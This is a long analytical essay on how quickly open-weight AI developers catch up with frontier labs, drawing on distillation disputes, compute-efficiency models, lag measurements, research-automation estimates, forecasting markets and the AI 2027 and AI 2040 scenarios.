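Followers learn a lot from published papers. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model of its kind, surprised the public in September 2024, but according to SemiAnalysis, every major lab was already publishing research by the middle of that year on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Even a release without a paper shows followers that such a product can be built, and they can use it to see what a successful version does.

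Frontier labs now publish much less about how they build their models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Open developers still publish a good deal. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, for example, explains how the company changed the model's design and organised its training to get nearly 2.5 times the training efficiency. Frontier labs can adopt such improvements too, and if they do, the open developer gets no closer to them.

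A follower can avoid the cost of pre-training by downloading another developer's open-weight model and using its own compute for post-training. This is how a small company can have a competitive model within weeks. It mainly helps weaker open developers reach the level of the best open-weight model. Followers can't catch up with the frontier labs just by downloading weights, because no frontier lab publishes the weights of its best model. Post-training can still improve a model somewhat beyond its starting point, as Moonshot showed when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

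Employees who switch companies take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed and why a large training run broke. Pilz and colleagues thought that by late 2023 efficiency gains were spreading mainly this way. For example, former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, an open developer, in 2023 and published a strong open-weight model that December. Such moves probably help Western followers more than Chinese ones, since an engineer can change jobs within San Francisco much more easily than move from San Francisco to Beijing. They are therefore probably not the main explanation for Moonshot's or DeepSeek's results.

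### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a strong model's answers to a large set of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce the same answers. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 together with six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on R1's outputs.

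The dispute is about distilling a rival's closed model against its terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models.

Even if the accusations are entirely correct, they don't show how much the exchanges helped. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected about 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. If distillation decided which open developer was best, MiniMax should have come out on top. The leading open-weight models since then have come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic's accusation didn't include Z.ai. (Anthropic may not have found everyone who was doing it.)

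The quantity of text also suggests that distillation could matter in post-training. If an exchange contains 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a pre-training run of 20 trillion, which is too little to have replaced pre-training. Post-training uses far less text, so 80 billion tokens from a frontier model could contribute a lot to it.

A student model also learns only from the teacher outputs it is trained on. Frontier labs usually hide or summarise their models' full reasoning, so these outputs are mostly finished answers. They cover only the tasks that the student's developer thought to include, which may be one reason open models do worse on private tests than on well-known public ones.

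SemiAnalysis mentions distillation as one reason why secrets don't last, but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. Training the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, would measure it directly, but the companies that could run that experiment have little reason to publish the result. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but the public evidence doesn't show whether by weeks or by months.

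### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues explain why this fall in cost need not eventually give all developers equally capable models.

In their model, performance p depends on investment i through two functions:

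p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the richest, get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

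Suppose a frontier lab, a medium-sized company and a lone researcher all want a model that can do some new task. The lab can afford to train one first. As training gets cheaper, the company can too, and eventually so can the researcher. By then the lab has moved on to something better, so more developers have access to the original capability but the lab is still ahead.

The model starts from simplifying assumptions that are later relaxed. The first is that everybody's spending stays constant, whereas leaders have increased theirs faster than others. The second is that everybody benefits equally from new algorithms, whereas leaders keep some of theirs secret. Dropping these two assumptions makes the leader's advantage bigger. The third is that developers can use only what they train themselves. Dropping it to allow for open weights, paid access or theft makes capabilities spread faster.

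The leader can also run into a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute could hardly improve them, so everybody else caught up. If AI research had a similar ceiling, followers would eventually catch up there too, but for now the best closed models keep improving.

Falling costs can explain some of the catching up. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training to a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 22 months.

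Open developers catch up much faster than the 3.6-fold rate would predict. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the estimated compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. For falling costs alone to explain this, training would have to get more than a hundred times cheaper in a year. The 3.6-fold rate comes from older work on images, and language models may well have improved faster. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that copying matters a great deal.

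### Does each catch-up take half as long?

SemiAnalysis describes the race as a repeating cycle in which a frontier lab tries something new and jumps ahead, then other developers work out the method, copy it and close the capability gap. SemiAnalysis divides the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the first, labs mostly made models bigger. The second began in September 2024 with models that reason at length, and the third began in late 2025 with agents that carry out long tasks using a computer.

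It claims that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. It measures catch-up time from the era's first closed model to the first open-weight model with an equal or better score. In the table below, the first era's catch-up time is based on an assumed start in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers. The last column divides the catch-up time by the average time between frontier releases in that era.

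| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Months | Days between frontier releases | Catch-up time, in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.7 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 | 3.6 |

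The first step is very close to a halving. The second is close to a halving if measured from Opus 4.5 (4.8 months is 56% of 8.5), but less so from GPT-5.2 (71%). The trend therefore has only two steps, and the size of the second depends on the choice of model. GPT-5.2 is the more natural starting point if the measure is test scores, because it scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

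The lag in the first era is uncertain too. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so another open model may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. If we measure from the last frontier model of that era instead of the first, the lag is about seven months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to DeepSeek V3 matching it that December. The latest era's lag of five or six months is only a modest improvement on that.

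Other measurements don't show a halving either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag grew slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026. On SemiAnalysis's tests, Kimi K3 may even be ahead of Claude Fable 5, which came out about five weeks earlier. But SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

The cycle itself is a good description of what happened, and catching up does seem to take fewer months than it did in 2023. The last column of the table shows why this hasn't put open developers in front. Frontier labs also release models much more often. Before an open model caught up in the first two eras, the frontier labs had time for about two more releases, and in the third they had time for about three. (Each release may now be a smaller step.)

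### The same lag can hide a growing gap

The capability gap between the leader and a follower can grow even if the follower's lag in months stays constant. If the leader improves by 2 index points a month and the follower reaches each level four months later, the capability gap is 2 × 4 = 8 points, which happens to match Epoch AI's averages for early 2026. If the leader's pace doubles to 4 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 4 × 4 = 16 points.

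The lag also starts to grow only some time after a follower begins losing ground. Suppose a leader and a follower four months behind it both gain 2 points a month, and then the leader's pace doubles. For the next four months, the follower is passing through levels that the leader reached at its old pace, so the lag stays at four months while the capability gap grows from 8 points to 16. The lag then starts to grow, and a year after the leader sped up, it is eight months and the capability gap is 32 points.

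This gives a rough check on how open developers have progressed since Anthropic sped up. If the closed frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, and open developers had started four months behind and kept their old pace, they would have been about nine months behind by December 2026. On general public tests, they were about three months behind. Either open developers sped up too, or the public frontier accelerated much less than Anthropic's internal models did. Both are plausible, since METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers.

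### When copying could turn into overtaking

A follower that only copies the leader, four months late, will always be four months behind. It can pass the leader only if its own improvements add more than the leader gains during the delay. If the leader gains 2 points a month, that means more than 8 points, and at 4 points a month, more than 16.

A slower leader makes this easier. If the leader improved by only half a point a month, a follower with the same four-month delay would need just over 2 points of its own. Leaders could slow down if they reach a ceiling, run short of money or chips, or agree to a slowdown that followers don't join.

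A follower could also get more compute, which would let it run more of its own experiments and shorten the delay. The five AI developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips. Amazon and Meta don't have that problem, and both released strong open-weight models in late 2026, but Meta keeps its best models closed. A company that buys enough compute to lead may no longer want to release its best models openly.

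A follower could still take a lead without copying. It can specialise, as several small developers did in 2023 when they beat GPT-4 in areas such as finance and role-playing with models that were much weaker overall. It can also find a new research idea that outweighs the leader's head start. It would then have to decide how much to publish, because frontier labs can copy too, and they have more compute.

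## Could a new research idea put an outsider in front?

A new research idea could bring an outsider level with the frontier labs, and a big enough one could put it in front. The lead would probably be short, because the labs can copy the idea and have far more compute to use it with. It would last only if copying took unusually long, or if the outsider reached advanced AI before anyone could copy it. (An outsider here is any developer with much less compute than the leaders, whether or not it publishes its models.)

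### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose the leader trains its models with 100 units of compute and an outsider has 10. If the outsider finds a method that gives the same results with a tenth of the compute, its 10 units do the work of 100, and it catches up with the leader. When the leader copies the method, its 100 units do the work of 1,000. Both developers then have better models than before, but the leader is ten times ahead again.

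The idea's value to the outsider therefore depends on how long the leader takes to copy it. Even a leader that understood the method on the first day would have to train a new model, and a large training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The outsider can use that time to raise money. If it gets from 10 units to 30 before the leader has copied the method, it ends up behind by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10.

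An outsider is unlikely to keep up with its rivals by having more ideas of the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. The main estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year, so the whole field takes one to two years to achieve a tenfold gain. If rivals copied everything within four months, an outsider would need to find a tenfold gain every four months by itself.

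*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leader's secrets slow down its followers, and an outsider that keeps its idea secret gains time in the same way. Open developers can keep fewer secrets, since anyone who downloads a model can see how it is built, though not necessarily how its developer trained it.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of copying began with o1-preview, a model from OpenAI, a closed lab. OpenAI said it had trained the model to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It also showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

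DeepSeek published R1 about four months later, with a paper explaining how it was trained. The company gave its existing model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned without any human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, and its score on a competition mathematics exam still rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The central idea was simple, and o1 had already shown that something like it worked.

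R1 didn't put DeepSeek in front. On SemiAnalysis's tests, it started 12.1 points behind o1, a smaller gap than the 35.8 points between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the previous era. OpenAI had also announced o3, a better reasoning model, a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek copied the basic idea quickly, but as the WeirdML results showed, open models took much longer to match the gains OpenAI had made with it.

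By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, which is about the size of the idea in the worked example. The leader had this idea first, so rivals' copying only stopped its advantage from lasting.

### What happened to DeepSeek's own ideas

DeepSeek has also had original ideas, and it published them. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind R1, which it introduced in February 2024. Reinforcement learning needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. Developers commonly trained a second model to predict this, often about as large as the first. GRPO does without the second model. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the others:

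advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model always gets a question right, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that question.

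DeepSeek's V2 model, from May 2024, introduced a way to save memory by compressing the data a model keeps about every earlier token while it writes. DeepSeek reported that the compressed data took 93% less memory than its previous large model needed. V3 followed in December with the same technique, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

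Other developers soon used these methods. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on almost the same design as V3, and Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models with a modified version of GRPO. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took from DeepSeek's papers. A year and a half after R1, Moonshot had the strongest open-weight model, so DeepSeek's ideas hadn't given it a lasting lead even among open developers.

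DeepSeek may also have been less unusual than its reputation suggests. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much performance each developer gets from a given amount of compute, after adjusting for release date. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. But these figures are based on a multiple-choice test, and they exclude the compute used for any teacher model, which makes developers that rely on distillation look more efficient than they are.

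### Do good ideas need a lot of compute?

In the worked example, the new method saves every developer the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important past methods save a larger proportion at larger scale. They define the gain from a new method as f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) units of compute matches training with the old one on C units. If f(C) grows with C, a developer with more compute gains more from the same idea.

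Researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction was about the same at every size they tried. The large exception was the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

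The early transformer gave a projected 352-fold gain at the amounts of compute in use in 2023. The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. The remaining improvements that the researchers tested or took from other work give a combined gain of about 2.6-fold. Multiplying the gains, using less rounded figures, gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

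An idea that helps more with more compute can leave the outsider who discovers it further behind. Suppose an idea makes compute four times as effective for a lab with 10 units and ten times as effective for a lab with 100. The outsider's 10 units then do the work of 40, which is still less than the leader's 100. Once the leader copies the idea, its 100 units do the work of 1,000, and its advantage grows from 10 times to 25 times.

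The outsider might also fail to notice that it has a great idea. If the gain is small at the only scale it can afford, it may well drop the method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better, which a small group would have little chance of discovering.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is a big weakness in the evidence because the factor of 352 is a projection to runs far bigger than any the researchers carried out. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted equations to the published results of many past models, found the scale-dependent part of progress negligible. Past data can't easily separate the two explanations, since later models had both better methods and more compute. The experiments are a more direct test, but they stop at methods from 2023 and don't cover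 reasoning models.

Finding an idea can also be much cheaper than getting the most out of it. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips, which a university could have afforded. Google published the idea, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Having both the idea and plenty of compute didn't guarantee Google the lead.

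Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about compute using different data. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Methods matter much more for reaching a level that someone else has already passed. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest fixed score on their test fell 50-fold in about two years. An outsider with good ideas can therefore match older frontier models with far less compute, which is mostly what open developers have done.

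All the models in this comparison were language models, though, and developers built most of them in broadly similar ways. The data show that compute decided who was ahead while everybody used the same general approach, but they can't show what would happen if somebody found a different one.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

An outsider with little compute may still have excellent researchers. Whether they can close the gap depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

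θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour. The constant θ sets the overall speed, φ captures whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The function F combines compute and labour into research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

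γ sets the relative importance of compute, but the more important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. More researchers can make up for a lack of compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

For example, the table shows how research effort changes when compute and labour are equally important (γ = 0.5), both start at one unit, and labour increases tenfold while compute stays the same.

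| σ | Effort after a tenfold increase in labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a lab responds by buying a lot more compute per employee, that suggests it can use compute in place of researchers. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

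For their second estimate, they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its biggest models. The result was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. Compute got cheaper, but the biggest models grew so fast that each full-size experiment got more expensive. Under this estimate, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more of these experiments.

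Small experiments could let an outsider compete if they predict what happens in large ones. A group with a tenth of the compute used in one frontier training run can't run a single full-size experiment, but it can run 100 at a thousandth of the size. If those are as informative as full-size experiments, the group's lack of compute hardly limits its research.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of full-size experiments never changed in their data, although the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final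 training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results wouldn't be affected, but they could be if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The 2026 follow-ups haven't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. They point out that small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. The labs could probably answer the question with their own records of which small experiments had results that held at full size.

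### A small group with a new approach

A new approach might need so little compute that a small group could use it to build advanced AI on its own. It then wouldn't matter much that richer rivals could later use the idea on a larger scale. Byrnes takes this scenario seriously in *Foom & Doom 1*, describing how a small team's system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time.

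Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most powerful AI to use a learning algorithm more like the human brain's than like those behind today's language models. The brain runs such an algorithm on about 20 watts. He guesses that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research. Thirty people could do that in a year or less, so rivals might have no time to copy their work.

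AlexNet is a modest precedent. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained this neural network on two gaming graphics cards and won an image recognition contest with it by a wide margin. Most of the field changed its methods within a few years. But Google bought the team's company within months of the win, and the largest benefits went to organisations that could train bigger networks.

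Several prominent researchers think another change of approach is due. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist for many years, to found AMI Labs, which works on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should keep learning from its own experience instead of from a fixed collection of human text.

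Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the biggest of these bets whose status is known. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to about ten times its previous compute. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

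In August, SSI was rumoured to have developed a language model that updates its own weights while it reads. Today's models mostly hold new information in temporary memory and lose it when the conversation ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, without confirmation from the company, that SSI had solved this problem, and suggested that such a model would make scale less of an advantage. One of SSI's investors said a launch was days away. No model had appeared by November 25, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026. It gave a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing to the public by the end of 2028.

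SSI's secrecy makes its ideas hard, but not impossible, to copy. Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of SSI's rivals, examined the research before investing. SSI is also a poor example of a cheap approach, since its next step is to buy a very large computer.

Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. Those are weak comparisons because few people were looking for either, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better ways to build AI. The frontier labs employ many of them and can test unusual ideas themselves.

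Sutton also made the best-known argument against clever ideas that need little compute. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that general methods that use ever more compute work best in the long run. A new approach that followed this pattern would start in a small group but need a large data centre to reach its best results.

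As of December 2026, none of the leading models came from a company founded on a bet on a new research idea. This is weak evidence against an outsider taking the lead that way, because a cheap breakthrough would probably show little promise until shortly before it worked. Such an upset is unlikely in any one year, but past trends among language models give little reason to rule it out.

### When AI has the ideas

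If AI does the research, a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, assuming the AI takes as much compute to run as today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands of people in research. An outsider with a tenth of the compute could run a tenth as many AI researchers, which could still be hundreds of thousands.

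Adding researchers brings diminishing returns because they often try the same things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ, as Whitfill and Wu do. If λ were 0.5 and AI did all the research, a leader with ten times the outsider's compute would make progress about 3.2 times (√10) as fast. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which the leader also has more of.

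AI can already do parts of this work. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that thought of research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Other AI systems solved a problem in AI safety research better than human experts did, and in some situations AI is better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

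AI can get far when ideas are cheap to check. In mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof for very little money, AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated human experts. A new way of making software run faster is also easy to test, but a developer may have to train a large model to find out whether a new model design works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with speeding up software than with designing large models.

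If AI generated many more research ideas, large experiments would become scarcer relative to ideas, which would favour whoever has the most compute. Better judgement about which ideas to test would help an outsider, because fewer experiments would be wasted. An outsider can also download an open-weight model for research, although it would usually be some months behind the leader's internal model.

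The leader's advantage won't necessarily keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it has been rising. If it reaches 15%, an outsider would need its new idea early, because the gap to the leader would grow every month.

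## Which developers do forecasters expect to get there first?

Most forecasters expect Google, Anthropic or OpenAI to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their odds imply a less than 20% chance that one of the open developers will be first, though hardly anyone has asked forecasters about open developers directly.

### Markets and forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make predictions and earn points for accuracy. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* opened on August 7, 2025. Manifold, a site where traders bet play money, has a similar question called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

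| | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 35.2% | 33.1% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | 18.9% | about 36% |

Manifold's last row includes 10% for Elon Musk's companies, 9% for governments and 6% for Meta. Another 10% is for "another specific company", and all of China's open developers have to share that with every other company in the world. Universities, non-profits and independent researchers, who build most of the models that are open-source in the strict sense, get 0.7% between them. On Metaculus, open developers would have had 19% in June 2026 even if everything outside the top three belonged to them. (That was a month before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.)

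Anthropic gained almost nine points on Metaculus in about seven months, during which it announced Mythos Preview. Forecasters were probably responding to the latest models, and they may have to update many more times before the first general AI system arrives. Another 2026 Metaculus forecast had a central estimate of November 2030 for that system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The crowds are also small. The Metaculus question had answers from 61 people by November 2025 and 78 by June. OpenAI led the Manifold market in the table, but The Information reported soon after Sutskever's November 2025 interview that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets.

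The Manifold market in the table names as winner whoever first shows the public a human-level AGI. The AI must match human professionals paid no more than the median for their job, in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Demonstrations, peer-reviewed papers and other verifiable evidence all count. A lab that built AGI but kept it secret could lose to a slower rival that made its AGI public first. If nobody has done it by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress.

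Neither question covers whether the winner will publish its weights. If Google built AGI and let everyone download it, the people who bet on Google would still be right.

Another Manifold market comes closest to comparing open and closed developers. It put the chance that AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to a model through an API at 67%. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on somebody else's machines. The market's rules give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples, but Moonshot, an open developer, also sells access to its models, so a "yes" wouldn't rule out an open developer.

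Metaculus users have also forecast what type of organisation will produce the first AGI. In 2026 they gave an 87% chance to a for-profit corporation and 11% to a government project. In 2024, on a question by the user MaxR, they gave 4% to a university group. The 87% includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are all for-profit companies.

Some markets depend entirely on what companies say about themselves. In Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the probability of an announcement was 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. The company must explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. Open and closed developers count equally, but the first to make the claim might just be the one that markets itself most aggressively. The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't help much because they cover when advanced AI will arrive, not who will build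 it.

### Scenarios with a leader, and one with a tie

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose American rivals are three to nine months behind. A fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. Because it uses invented companies, *AI 2027* predicts how much a lead of a few months would matter rather than which real company will win.

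In *AI 2027*, much of OpenBrain's advantage is compute. The company trains a public model with 10²⁷ operations, then builds data centres that could train one with 10²⁸ in 150 days. It also concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China puts its new chips into a single zone, which ends up with about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American lab. China's main way to catch up is to steal the weights of Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models.

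At one stage AI makes OpenBrain's research ten times as fast. A rival six months behind, still working at the old pace, would see OpenBrain make five years' worth of progress before it got to the same stage itself. This assumption does the most to keep OpenBrain in front. Without it, a lead of three to nine months looks like the lags that open developers have closed again and again. (METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about a doubling, but the story doesn't reach tenfold until 2027.)

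The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published the second scenario, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026. It is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. Anyone in the world can use the results. China signs partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with a forced tie.

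The deal can preserve the tie only as long as advanced AI needs a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Since a secret project could also use leaked ideas, the plan holds back better algorithms and gets most of its progress from more chips. The deal stops working once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because anybody could hide that many computers.

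One reader on the forum LessWrong thought that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another thought a small lab was unlikely to manage this, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, a share close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan already slows algorithmic progress a good deal. It was open to restricting what researchers may publish, but worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

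Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Many open developers instead publish their weights and withhold their training data. Under this plan, they could presumably publish far more about their methods but couldn't offer their best models for download.

The AI Futures Project also describes less ambitious plans, which Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* summarises. In one, the leading lab spends part of its lead on safety. In another, the United States sabotages China's programme and then spends part of its own lead on safety. Both plans require a lead long enough to use some of it this way, and a three-month lead leaves little time for that.

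### Where are the open models?

*AI 2027* mentions open source once, in passing. The LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"…* (2025) argues that this makes the story unrealistic. In February 2028, one of the scenario's models can offer plans for an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, as Epoch AI estimated at the time of the post, anyone could download an equally capable one in February 2029. The story runs to 2030 but never mentions such a model. The post adds that a slowdown at the frontier labs could make things worse, because people would have to live longer with dangerous open models before a superintelligence could protect them.

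Kokotajlo replied in the comments that some minor lab might release the equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028. By then the leader would have an army of superintelligences, which could probably find and stop a terrorist group using the open model. He said that he wasn't confident about this, that space had been very limited, and that the answer depends on how fast AI improves. He invited his critic to write an alternative scenario.

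Neither of them expects an open developer to get there first. They disagree about whether it matters who comes second.

Open models have since turned out to be about three months behind on general tests, much less than a year. Kokotajlo's answer to the critic could still hold, depending on how much faster the leader's research is going. At ten times the ordinary speed, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. At twice the speed, it equals only six months, and open models would probably be good enough to affect events.

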